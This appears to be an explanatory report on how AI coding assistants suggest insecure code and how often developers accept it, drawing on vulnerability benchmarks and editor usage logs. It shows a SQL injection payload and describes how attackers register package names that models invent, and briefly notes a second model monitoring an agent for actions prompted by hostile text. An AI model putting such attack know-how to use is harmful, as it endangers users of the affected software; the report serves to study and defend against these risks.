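# Developers Accepting AI Code Suggestions Without Review, and the Security Consequences

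## How a code suggestion becomes part of a program

An AI coding assistant proposes code to a software developer, either as text that appears while the developer types or as an answer in a chat window. One well-known example is Copilot, from the code-hosting company GitHub. A large language model produces the proposals by predicting what is likely to come next, given the code around the cursor and the patterns in its training data. Some of those patterns are insecure. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of MD5, a once-common method for protecting passwords that has since been broken. Models learned to suggest it because public code still contains it.

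A developer who accepts a flawed suggestion adds the flaw to the program. Acceptance means putting suggested code into the program, and review means a person reading the code to judge whether it is correct and safe. Developers can accept code without reviewing it. Researchers have asked how often developers accept insecure suggestions, whether people with an assistant write less secure code than people without one, and whether they know when their code is insecure.

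An assistant that only makes suggestions cannot change a program on its own. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions lists this as a safeguard ("No code changes occur without deliberate user action") and makes users responsible for reviewing what they accept. But a suggestion has consequences once someone accepts it, so the protection depends on what that person does before accepting it. Programming is a good place to measure this because each step leaves a record. Editors can log which suggestions appeared and which ones the developer accepted, version-control systems keep every later change, and public databases list many of the flaws that people find in released software.

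### Inline completion, chat and agents

An inline completion appears as dimmed text at the cursor and can be anything from the end of a line to a whole block. In Microsoft's editor VS Code, the developer presses Tab to accept it, presses Escape to dismiss it, or ignores it and keeps typing. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* also describes commands for accepting only the next word or line. A related feature proposes edits elsewhere in the file: one press of Tab moves the cursor to the proposed edit, and a second press accepts it. Tab works whether or not the developer has read the suggestion.

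In a chat, the developer asks for code in ordinary language and the answer appears in a side panel, where it doesn't affect the program until the developer moves it into a file. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Copilot Chat view features* describes three ways to do this: a button that applies a block of code to the matching place in the file, another that inserts it at the cursor, and copying. Some researchers have used copying to measure acceptance. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) counted an answer as accepted when a participant copied it into the main editor. They note that this count misses answers that influenced a participant's code without being copied, and that it doesn't account for later edits.

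A coding agent edits files and runs commands over many steps, and the developer may accept its code after it is already in place. In Copilot sessions in VS Code, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, the agent's edits are saved to disk before the developer chooses Keep or Undo. Anyone who runs the program in the meantime runs the changed version. Choosing Keep, for one edit or for all of them at once, only clears the "pending" mark. The list of pending edits leaves out changes the agent made through terminal commands, so a developer who checks every item may still miss something. When the agent works in the cloud, the developer instead reviews a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that has not yet been added to the project.

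Developers can also approve changes in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several permission modes. In Manual mode, it stops for approval before most edits and commands. Another mode lets it edit files in the working folder without asking, for developers who prefer to look at the changes afterwards. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, a second model checks actions in place of the user. Recent versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode unless the settings specify another mode. The second model blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. These checks are not a security review of the code the agent writes, and Anthropic warns users not to rely on auto mode in place of reviewing sensitive operations.

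These ways of working overlap. The chat panel in current versions of VS Code runs agents that can change files directly, as Microsoft's *Use chat in VS Code* describes, so a developer who types a question may get an explanation or finished edits.

### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make a program do what its owner does not want. The formal definition in NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US government's vulnerability database, requires that exploiting the flaw damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means that the attacker can read data, alter it, or put the system out of use.

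Researchers usually label the flaws they find with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of types of software and hardware weakness. MITRE, the US nonprofit that runs the list, reports in *News & Events* (2026) that version 5.0, released in October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* notes that a particular flaw in a particular product receives a different label, a CVE number, once it is publicly known.

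MITRE (2009) described a weakness as a general type of developer error that can become a vulnerability when it is in a part of deployed software that attackers may be able to reach. This distinction limits what many of the studies can show. A researcher who scans a few lines of suggested code can identify a weakness, but whether anyone could exploit it depends on a surrounding program that may not exist.

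### A query that passes its tests

SQL injection (CWE-89) ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third a year earlier. It is also easy to understand without a background in programming.

Suppose a developer is writing the order-history page of an online shop. Customers log in, type a product name into a search box, and see their own past orders for that product. The developer begins the function and the assistant suggests this:

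```python
query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + user
         + "' AND product = '" + product + "'")
db.execute(query)
```

The code builds a query in SQL, the language that programs use to give commands to databases, by joining fixed pieces of text to two variables: the name of the logged-in customer and whatever that customer typed. When Dana logs in and searches for a lamp, the database receives:

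```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'dana' AND product = 'lamp'
```

The suggested code returns Dana's lamp orders. The developer tests the page with a product Dana has bought and with one she hasn't, gets the right answer both times, and moves on.

Later a customer with the account name eve types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the search box. Now the database receives:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'eve' AND product = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
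```

The apostrophe after the x closes the quotation that the developer's code had opened, so the database treats everything after it as part of the command instead of the product name. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so a row now qualifies if it belongs to eve and concerns product x, or if the letter a equals itself. The second condition is always true, so the page lists every customer's orders. MITRE's *CWE-89* demonstrates the same attack on a table of items, then a more destructive one. In the second attack, the attacker's input ends the query with a semicolon and adds a command that deletes the table's contents, and many database servers will run both.

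The safe version is no longer than the unsafe one:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND product = ?"
db.execute(query, (user, product))
```

This is a parameterized query. The question marks are placeholders for values, which the program passes separately from the command. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a nonprofit that works on software security, explains that the developer has to define all of the SQL first and supply the values afterwards, so the database can always distinguish code from data. The database therefore treats Eve's input as a product name, which matches no order.

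| Typed into the search box | Joined strings | Parameterized query |
|---|---|---|
| `lamp` | the customer's own lamp orders | the customer's own lamp orders |
| `child's lamp` | a database error | the customer's own orders for a child's lamp |
| `x' OR 'a'='a` | every customer's orders | no orders |

An ordinary test resembles the first row. It gives the program an input that a normal user might type and compares the result with the expected one. This tests functional correctness, meaning whether the code does its intended job. Both versions pass, because they differ only when the input contains an apostrophe, and a developer checking whether search works has no particular reason to type one. The developer might happen to search for a product or surname with an apostrophe, as in the second row, and the unsafe version would then visibly fail. Even then, the developer may wrongly conclude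 that the solution is to remove apostrophes from the input. MITRE discusses the surname O'Reilly, where removing the apostrophe might reduce the risk of injection but would leave the wrong name in the database.

In a study by Perry and colleagues, one participant had to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database table. The participant asked the assistant for the function, received a query built by joining strings, and copied it into the editor.

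### The checks a flaw must pass

Several checks may stop a flaw like this one between the assistant's suggestion and the program's release. Projects differ in how many of these checks they use and in what order.

The first check is the developer's own reading, if it happens at all. Developers can read an inline completion before pressing the key to accept it, but they often read an agent's code only after it is already in the files. Reading helps only if the developer knows what to look for. The joined query looks like reasonable SQL, but it is dangerous because of an input that isn't shown on the screen.

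Functional tests come next. Microsoft advises developers to run the relevant tests before they rely on an accepted suggestion, which is sound advice about correctness. In its exercise, the developer checks a suggested function for adding numbers by running it on three lists and comparing the sums. The joined query would pass the same kind of check. Perry and colleagues describe a participant who received correct but insecure code for signing a message, fixed a missing import, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the answer. The assistant can also write the tests, but GitHub cautions that generated tests may not cover every scenario.

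Static analysis automatically inspects code for flaws without running it. One technique that Sandoval and colleagues list is information-flow analysis, which can trace text from a search box to the point where it enters a database command, making it well suited to finding SQL injection. Static analysis is less good at finding design flaws. Perry and colleagues cite a secure-programming contest in which vulnerabilities came more often from misunderstood security concepts than from the implementation mistakes that static analysis tools mostly look for. Other tools test the running program. Fuzzers, for example, feed it many random inputs to try to make it fail.

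The last step is review by a colleague, usually of a pull request. Sandoval and colleagues regard human review as often essential for certain classes of flaw, and relied mainly on manual analysis in their own study. But a reviewer has the same difficulty as the author and sees the code later, after it passes its tests. Some tools now add a second model as a reviewer, which may well catch flaws but is not the same as a person reading the code. VS Code's Copilot sessions, for example, can use another model to criticize the agent's plans, code and tests.

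### Counting the flaws that get through

A short formula keeps these steps apart:

flaws shipped = N × v × a × (1 − d)

N is the number of suggestions shown to developers, and v is the share of them that are vulnerable. Developers accept a share a of the vulnerable ones, and later checks catch a share d of those. Suppose that an assistant shows 1,000 suggestions, of which 10% are vulnerable. That makes 100. If developers accept 30% of these, 30 flaws enter the program, and if later checks catch half of them, 15 remain in the released software:

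1,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 15

If developers accept 90% of the vulnerable suggestions and nothing else changes, 45 flaws remain after the later checks. To bring that back to 15, those checks would have to catch about 83% of the accepted flaws instead of 50%. These figures are invented and only illustrate how the factors combine. Real values of v depend heavily on the task. Sandoval and colleagues cite early tests of Copilot that found weaknesses in about 2% of answers to general programming problems and in 40% of suggestions where security was at stake.

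The factor a is the share of insecure suggestions that developers accept, whereas the acceptance rate that companies report covers all suggestions shown. If developers recognize insecure code and reject it, a will be lower than the overall rate. If they cannot tell the difference, the two will be about equal, and a could even be higher if insecure suggestions look simpler or more familiar. An ordinary usage log cannot show which is the case, because it records what the developer accepted but not whether the code was safe.

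Reading a suggestion before accepting it lowers a, and reading the code afterwards raises d. When an agent's edits go straight into the files and stay there unless somebody undoes them, a may come close to 1, so nearly all the protection has to come from d. The formula has a fixed d, but a developer who trusts the assistant may well test and read less, which would lower d.

Some flaws do not fit the formula because they can arise from a combination of suggestions that are each sound on their own. Sandoval and colleagues describe a line of code that safely writes text into an area of memory, but becomes a vulnerability if the program has already released that memory. Developers also edit the suggestions they accept, which can remove a flaw or introduce one.

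The larger omission is the code that developers would have written by themselves, since they also introduce SQL injection flaws without an assistant. If a developer writing the same code by hand would have made 40 such mistakes, and later checks would have caught half of them, 20 flaws would have shipped. The first calculation had 15 shipped flaws, so the assistant would have reduced the total by five. If the developer would have made only 10 mistakes by hand, five would have shipped, and the assistant would have added ten. Sandoval and colleagues make a related point against tests that treat the model as if it wrote programs alone, on "autopilot". They argue that some developers may accept buggy suggestions naively, while others may accept only safe ones and use the time they save to fix other bugs. The most direct way to find out which effect is larger is an experiment with a control group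 that does the same tasks without the assistant.

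## How often assistants suggest insecure code

In the simplest security test of a coding assistant, researchers give a model programming tasks and check the code it produces for flaws, with no developer involved. This gives an estimate of v, the share of suggestions that are vulnerable. Published estimates range from about 2% to about 80%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks researchers chose and how they looked for flaws.

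### Why early tests of Copilot found both 40% and 2%

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested a preview release of Copilot. They used MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses to write short, unfinished programs, each with a gap where a careless completion would introduce a particular weakness. One program generates three random numbers and needs code to convert them to text. Copilot's top suggestion reserved 32 characters for each result, but some numbers need more, so the program could write past the end of the reserved memory. Attackers can sometimes use such an error to take over a system.

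The researchers requested up to 25 completions for each of 89 scenarios, which produced 1,689 usable programs. About 40% contained the weakness being tested. The rate varied widely by type of weakness. It was 19% for cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays a visitor's text in a way that lets it run as code in other people's browsers. It was 60% for path traversal, which lets a visitor reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use.

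A developer who uses inline completion normally sees one suggestion, so Pearce and colleagues also reported on the completion that Copilot ranked first. It was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios in their main set, or 44%.

The researchers' counting rules were lenient. They counted a program as vulnerable only if the flaw was definite, so an insecure database query didn't count if the suggestion ended before the program sent the query. They also looked for just one weakness per scenario, although many of the programs had others. The 40% figure is therefore probably too low for these scenarios. But every scenario was risky by design, so it doesn't measure the share of all Copilot code that is insecure.

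The figure of about 2% comes from Siddiq and colleagues (2022), who gave Copilot ordinary programming problems as part of a broader study of code quality. *Exploring the Problems, their Causes and Solutions of AI Pair Programming* (2023) reports that they found 18 types of "code smell" in Copilot's suggestions. Code smells are patterns that suggest poor design and may have nothing to do with security.

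The two results are compatible. A security mistake is much easier to make in a function that builds a database query from a visitor's text than in one that sorts a list of numbers. Suppose that one task in 20 (an invented figure) presents an opportunity for such a mistake, and that the assistant writes the insecure version in 40% of those tasks. The overall rate would then be 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. The true share of such tasks surely differs between a team that builds login pages and one that analyzes weather data. Applying a published rate to a real project requires knowing that share, which these tests do not measure.

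Copilot has improved since 2021, but later versions still generated insecure code, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review of research on the tool.

### Comparing Copilot with people who had made the same mistake

A rate of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people make the same mistakes. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) used a database of vulnerabilities that developers had introduced into C and C++ projects and later fixed. They deleted the flawed lines and everything after them from each affected file, then let Copilot continue from there. They compared its suggestion with both the original flaw and the fix. When it matched neither exactly, three graduate students judged which one it resembled, without knowing which version was flawed.

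Copilot repeated the original flaw in 51 of 153 cases (33%) and wrote the fix in 39 (25%). In the other 63, its code matched neither. It did worst on missing input checks, where it sometimes repeated the flaw but never wrote the fix.

Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, but their comparison doesn't support this. The database includes only cases where a person introduced a flaw, so the human failure rate is 100% by design. A second developer given the same unfinished file would presumably avoid the flaw some of the time too. A fair comparison would also have to include places where people wrote safe code, to measure how often Copilot would have introduced a flaw there.

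The study also did not check the 63 unmatched cases for new vulnerabilities. If they are left out, Copilot repeated the flaw in 51 of the remaining 90 cases, or 57%. Copilot was also given only one file, whereas the original developer may have known the rest of the project. Its training data may have included the flawed code, the fix, or both. The study shows that Copilot often makes the same mistake as a person who started from the same code, but not whether a team that adopts the tool will end up with more flaws or fewer.

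### Veracode's repeated tests

The longest-running series of tests with the same tasks comes from Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing flaws in code. Its researchers wrote 80 tasks, each a short, incomplete function with a comment describing what the missing code should do. The tasks cover four programming languages and four weaknesses: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection, in which an attacker inserts false or misleading entries into a program's logs. Each task can be completed securely or insecurely, and the instructions do not mention security. Veracode's own static analysis tool then checks the completed function.

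Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) reprints 2025 results in which more than 100 models produced secure code in 55% of tasks on average. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) puts the average at 56% in July 2026. Of the 11 models in that round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the others. Models built for programming did no better than general-purpose ones.

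Veracode presents the flat average as evidence that security has stalled while models have become better at nearly everything else. The results by weakness suggest a different reading. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gives these pass rates:

| Weakness | Tasks with secure code |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% |
| SQL injection | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
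| Log injection | 13% |

For the first two weaknesses, the secure solution is always right. A parameterized query, for example, is safe whether or not an attacker controls the input. For the other two, the right solution depends on where the text came from, and the model is given only a single function. Veracode acknowledges that the models "have no way of determining this information" from the task. They could clean all text as a precaution, but text already cleaned elsewhere in the program may then display incorrectly.

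Half of the test therefore asks for a decision that the task does not give the model enough information to make. If a model never made a mistake with SQL or cryptography and did no better on the other two weaknesses, its average would be only 57%. An average that stays near 55% is weak evidence that models have stopped improving, because this test leaves them little room to show improvement. (The four rates in the table average 49%, so Veracode presumably calculated its headline figure from a somewhat different set of results.)

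The ranking of models also calls for caution. GPT-5 Mini had the best score in October 2025, at 72%, which is higher than the best score in 2026. On 80 tasks, the difference between 72% and 68% is about three tasks. Veracode also did not test whether the code worked, although its researchers checked a small sample by hand and rarely found code that was secure only because it failed to do the task.

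Veracode has a commercial interest in the result, and its 2026 announcement recommends several of its own products. Its data are still worth considering because the company describes its method in some detail and discusses the weak points. However, its summaries overstate the findings. The spring update states that "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities" when nobody gives security guidance, but the test measured 80 tasks that Veracode chose because each could be completed with insecure code.

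*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026), a small academic test of recent models, also found high rates of insecure code. It gave four Claude models 26 Python tasks covering nine common weaknesses, repeated each task 20 times, and checked the results with two scanners. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with no scanner findings in 54% of its first drafts. The share was 47% for Sonnet 4.6, 35% for the newer Sonnet 5, and 31% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. These tasks were also risky by design, and Surikov counted anything either scanner reported, a stricter rule than Pearce and colleagues used.

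### Code that works and is still insecure

A security test that ignores whether code works can overstate or understate the risk. An empty function is secure but useless, and a developer will probably discard a suggestion that fails immediately, whatever flaws it contains. The share of working code that is insecure is a more useful measure, because developers have reason to keep code that works. Two recent benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) measure both security and correctness on the same programs.

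In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had models write complete backends, the server programs that answer requests from a web application's users. They combined 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. They ran functional tests on each program, then attacked it with exploits written by security experts. One application is a calculator that receives a sum as text. The easiest way to build it is to run the text as code with a built-in command, which gives the right answer to 2 + 2 but also runs any program a visitor sends.

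OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs for about 60% of tasks, the highest rate among the 11 models. The highest rate for programs that both worked and withstood the attacks was 35%, by o3-mini. The attacks succeeded against roughly half of each model's working programs.

These attacks avoid a weakness of static analysis, which can flag safe code and miss whole classes of flaw. A successful attack proves that the program is vulnerable. Programs that withstood every attack may still have flaws that the experts did not think to test for, so the true share of insecure programs could be higher than half.

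*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on existing projects. Vibe coding means describing the software one wants in ordinary language and reviewing little of the resulting code. The researchers found 186 cases in open-source Python projects where a developer had written a feature with a vulnerability and somebody had later fixed the vulnerability. In each case, they removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. They then ran the project's functional tests, along with security tests based on the fix.

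The agent that produced the most working code, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 57% of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure on only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable. One task was to write the password check for Django, a widely used web framework. The agent's version passed the functional tests, but for some accounts it returned an answer immediately instead of doing the usual slow calculation. An attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

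Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the study, completed 37% of tasks, about twice the 18% that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed in the same agent. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure also doubled, from 6.5% to 12.9%. About 65% of the working solutions were therefore insecure with either model. This suggests that the newer model produced a larger number of secure solutions mainly because more of its solutions worked.

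The 79% figure has the same selection problem as the study by Asare and colleagues. A person had already made a security mistake in each of these features, so mistakes are unusually easy to make in them. The rate on a random selection of features would presumably be much lower. Both benchmarks also tested models from 2025 or earlier, which stronger models have since replaced, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

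The main tests differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Test | Tasks | How the researchers looked for flaws | Insecure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Short programs with a risky gap | Scanner and manual inspection, one weakness per task | About 40% of usable programs |
| Veracode, 2026 | Single functions, four weaknesses | The company's own scanner | 44% of tasks |
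| Surikov | 26 risky Python tasks | Two scanners, any finding | 46% to 69% of first drafts |
| Vero and colleagues | Complete backends | Attacks on the running program | About half of working programs |
| Zhao and colleagues | Features that a person once got wrong | Security tests based on the later fix | 79% of working solutions from the agent with Claude 4 Sonnet |

The rows in the table cannot be averaged, and they don't show a trend over time. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) had similar difficulty combining the 24 studies they reviewed in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*. Those studies used different tasks and measures, and they reported both better and worse quality, including security.

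### Asking for secure code

Most of these tests don't mention security in the request, on the reasonable assumption that many developers don't either. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested whether mentioning it helps, using a function that removes an email address from a database. Without any mention of security, 6 of Copilot's 25 completions were vulnerable to SQL injection. When they added "in a secure manner" to the comment describing the function, the number rose to 10. With 25 completions in each group, the increase may be chance, but there was no sign of an improvement.

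Some later models respond better to security reminders. When Vero and colleagues added a general reminder to follow good security practice to their instructions, the share of working, secure programs rose considerably for the three reasoning models they examined but did not change significantly for the others. For a few applications, including a message board, the results went from mostly insecure to almost entirely secure. In those cases, the models could already write secure code but usually did not until reminded.

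The researchers also tried listing the specific vulnerabilities that each application might have. This produced the most programs that both worked and were secure, but generally reduced the number that worked at all. Vero and colleagues point out that this approach is also unrealistic, because a developer who could list every vulnerability in advance would need much less help.

Zhao and colleagues found smaller gains. Their basic instructions already included a general security reminder, so the 79% figure is for an agent that had received one. They then tried two stronger versions with the same agent and model:

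| Instructions | Working solutions | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent first picks the likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the relevant weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Even when the instructions named the weakness, about 73% of the working solutions were insecure. When the agent had to choose which weaknesses to consider, it chose about seven per task and often missed the relevant one. Some solutions that had been working and secure stopped working under these instructions, perhaps because the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements.

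Other research reports much larger effects. Surikov cites a study of GPT models in which a security-minded introduction to the request reduced vulnerability rates by up to 56%, and another in which detailed guidance for each weakness reduced them by 94.5%. In Surikov's own experiment, a second model reviewed each draft, and the first model then revised it using that review and the scanner results. Scanner findings fell by 57% on average, although about 18% of the revisions introduced a new type of finding. The same scanners supplied some of the advice and measured the result, which favors this approach. All of Surikov's measures count scanner findings, so they would not reveal a drop in working code like the one Zhao and colleagues observed.

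Adding a security reminder to a prompt takes almost no effort and may help, especially with a reasoning model. Developers still need to check the code, and the most effective instructions require them to know which flaw to worry about.

### Packages that do not exist

Some suggestions are insecure even though the code itself has no flaws. Most programs rely on packages, ready-made software that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that predicts likely text can produce a plausible name for a package that nobody has published. Normally the installation fails, and the developer loses a few minutes.

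Anyone can register an unused package name. An attacker can therefore ask a model typical developer questions, note which nonexistent packages it recommends, and publish malicious software under one of those names. The next developer who follows the same recommendation will install the attacker's code without seeing an error message.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples with 16 models and checked whether the recommended packages existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained more than 205,000 different invented package names. The models tested are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

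These percentages are not comparable with the vulnerability rates above, because an invented name is harmless until somebody registers it. The usual checks are also less useful here. A scanner that looks for insecure patterns in the developer's own code would not normally flag a line that loads a package. Looking the name up in the registry exposes an invented package only if an attacker has not yet registered it, so a developer also has to check who published the package and whether other people use it.

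### What the tests leave out

All of these tests apply the scanner or the attack directly to the model's code. They measure v in the formula from the previous section, but not a or d. They treat every suggestion as accepted, as Sandoval and colleagues also did in one condition of their experiment. Two assistants with the same v could lead to very different numbers of flaws if one made its mistakes easier to see.

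The tests also give the model a tidy request and a fixed starting point. A developer at work might ask a follow-up question, paste in an error message, or accept half a suggestion and rewrite the rest. Each of these changes what the model sees next, and an experiment by Pearce and colleagues suggests that such changes can greatly affect the security of the code it produces. They placed another database function above the function that removes an email address. None of Copilot's 18 completions was open to SQL injection when the neighboring function was safe, but 17 of 18 were when it was vulnerable.

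The rate v therefore depends partly on the code already in the file, including any suggestions the developer has accepted. A developer who accepts one insecure query may then get more of them, and a test that starts every task with a fresh file would not measure this effect.

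## What usage logs show about accepting single suggestions

Researchers study what developers do with suggestions using the logs that editors send to the company running the assistant. Some cover thousands of people doing their ordinary work. The logs show the overall acceptance rate, but not the rate for insecure suggestions (a in the earlier formula) or whether anybody read the code. The main published logs cover inline completions, not the approval of an agent's actions.

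### What an editor records

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) describes the events that GitHub collected from Copilot users. The first is an "opportunity", a moment when the software determines that a completion might be useful. Copilot may then show a completion, and the developer may accept it. The software checks accepted text after 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 5 minutes and 10 minutes. It records whether the text is unchanged and whether it is "mostly unchanged", with edits amounting to less than a third of it.

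Refusals are harder to interpret, because a developer can refuse a suggestion by ignoring it. JetBrains, which makes code editors, counts a completion as cancelled if the developer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. It doesn't count one as cancelled if the developer keeps typing, as de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues explain in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026).

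The GitHub figures come from 2,047 people who used a free preview of Copilot in early 2022 and answered a survey. Over four weeks, the average user saw 1,872 completions and accepted 504 of them, or 27%. Many of these did not stay as they were for long:

| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Unchanged or mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
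| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

Developers changed more than a third of accepted completions within half a minute, so they often seem to accept code as a starting point. A change suggests that the developer gave the code some attention. If the code stays unchanged, the developer may have checked it and liked it, or may never have looked at it again. The database query described earlier, built by joining strings, would probably still be unchanged after ten minutes because it works.

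### Counting rules at Meta, Red Hat and ZoomInfo

Meta built its own assistant, CodeCompose, and introduced it to its developers in spring 2023. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) reports that 16,000 developers saw 4.5 million suggestions and accepted 22% of them. These figures include only suggestions that stayed on the screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that the developer had a chance to see and understand them.

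Counting only suggestions that stay on the screen for at least three quarters of a second can change the acceptance rate considerably. In an invented example, 100 suggestions appear, 40 vanish almost at once because the developer keeps typing, and the developer accepts 13 of the other 60. The acceptance rate is 13% of all suggestions but 22% of those that stayed on the screen. Three quarters of a second may be long enough to notice a line of code, but it is hardly long enough to check it.

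Murali and colleagues also compared the number of characters in accepted suggestions with the number that developers typed, leaving out large pastes and restructuring. About 8% of the characters came from CodeCompose. This share depends on how often suggestions appear and how long they are, so it can be low even when developers accept many of them.

Neither of Meta's figures reflects what happens after acceptance. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) tried to correct for this in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*. Ansible is a language for automating the setup and management of computers. In Lightspeed, an assistant from the software company Red Hat, the user describes a task in a line of ordinary language, presses Enter, and receives about six lines of code.

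The researchers looked at 3,910 people who used the service on more than one day between April 2023 and May 2024. These users received 62,099 suggestions and accepted 65.9% of them. They then did the following with the accepted ones:

| What the user did next | Share of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|
| Left the code unchanged | 60.6% |
| Edited less than half of it | 13.9% |
| Edited less than half, but replaced the module (the part that defines the action) | 0.7% |
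| Edited half or more | 6.6% |
| Deleted it | 18.2% |

Sahoo and colleagues propose a stricter measure, "strong acceptance", which requires the user to accept the suggestion, keep it, edit less than half of it, and leave its critical parts unchanged. Only the first two rows of the table qualify, which lowers the rate from 65.9% to 49.1% of all suggestions. Both rates are much higher than Meta's, probably in part because Lightspeed users request each suggestion by describing what they want.

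The researchers suggest that some users found the gray preview text hard to review, so they accepted the code first, looked at it properly afterwards, and then deleted it. Others may have been trying out different descriptions. If the first explanation is right, some of the deletions are evidence of review. Strong acceptance is a better measure of whether a suggestion was useful, but it also includes code that a user accepted and never looked at again.

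*Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) covers a somewhat more recent log, from 26 days in November and December 2024, when more than 400 developers at the data company ZoomInfo had Copilot. They accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines, so they must have accepted shorter suggestions more often, taken parts of longer ones, or both. ZoomInfo counted a suggestion as accepted even if the developer accepted only part of it, and the 33% figure gives every suggestion equal weight regardless of length.

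ZoomInfo calculates a team's acceptance rate by averaging its developers' individual rates, so an occasional user counts as much as a constant one. Before the full rollout, the company ran a two-week trial in which everyone first completed training in security code review. Afterwards, 72 participants rated their confidence in assessing security vulnerabilities at 8.2 out of 10 on average. The acceptance log doesn't show whether that confidence was justified.

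### Logs from 2025 and 2026

The earlier figures describe assistants that have since been replaced, but newer logs show similar rates. At JetBrains, de Moor and colleagues report that developers accept about 31% of the completions they see. The rate depends on which completions the software displays as well as on their quality, so similar rates don't mean that completions have barely improved since 2022. At JetBrains, the software displays only 31% of the completions the model generates.

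Companies can raise the acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, added a filter to an assistant at a research center. The filter used signs such as typing speed and recent acceptances to predict whether the developer would want a suggestion, and withheld those that seemed unwanted. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, although the code-writing model stayed the same.

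Withholding suggestions probably explains only part of that rise. The filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests and let 1,422 through. If developers had still wanted 18.4% of all 2,190, they would have accepted 403, or 28% of those that got through. They accepted 486, or 34%. The difference could reflect different tasks, more practice with the tool, or more patience with suggestions that interrupted less often. The study compared two periods without random assignment, and only nine developers used the assistant regularly.

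JetBrains ran a stronger test, comparing groups of users with and without a filter over the same period. The filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48% in relative terms, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, although this drop could be due to chance. The higher acceptance rate therefore did not mean that the assistant contributed more code.

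In another recent log, acceptance appeared to depend heavily on the developer's habits. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied about 66,000 suggestions made to 113 developers at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted many before. Accepted and refused suggestions did not differ meaningfully in length or in similarity to the preceding code.

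The researchers then trained a small model to predict acceptance from the developer's history, the project's history and the editor version. Without any information about the suggestion itself, the model was right 92% of the time on a balanced set of accepted and refused suggestions. Some of that accuracy may come from differences between periods, because the editor version was among the most useful predictors and changed along with the underlying model. Al Awad and colleagues' filter, which also did not use the code as input, was less accurate. It ranked an accepted suggestion above a refused one about 73% of the time. The developer's recent acceptance rate was the best predictor in their data too.

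Developers who accept suggestions out of habit would produce this pattern, but so would developers whose work suits the assistant, because they get good suggestions day after day and have reason to keep accepting them. The logs don't distinguish between these explanations, so the results don't prove that developers ignore the code.

| Log | Counting rule | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2022 | Accepted completions divided by all those shown | 27% |
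| Murali and colleagues, 2023 data | Only suggestions displayed for at least 750 milliseconds | 22% |
| Sahoo and colleagues, 2023–24 data | Returning users, any acceptance | 65.9% |
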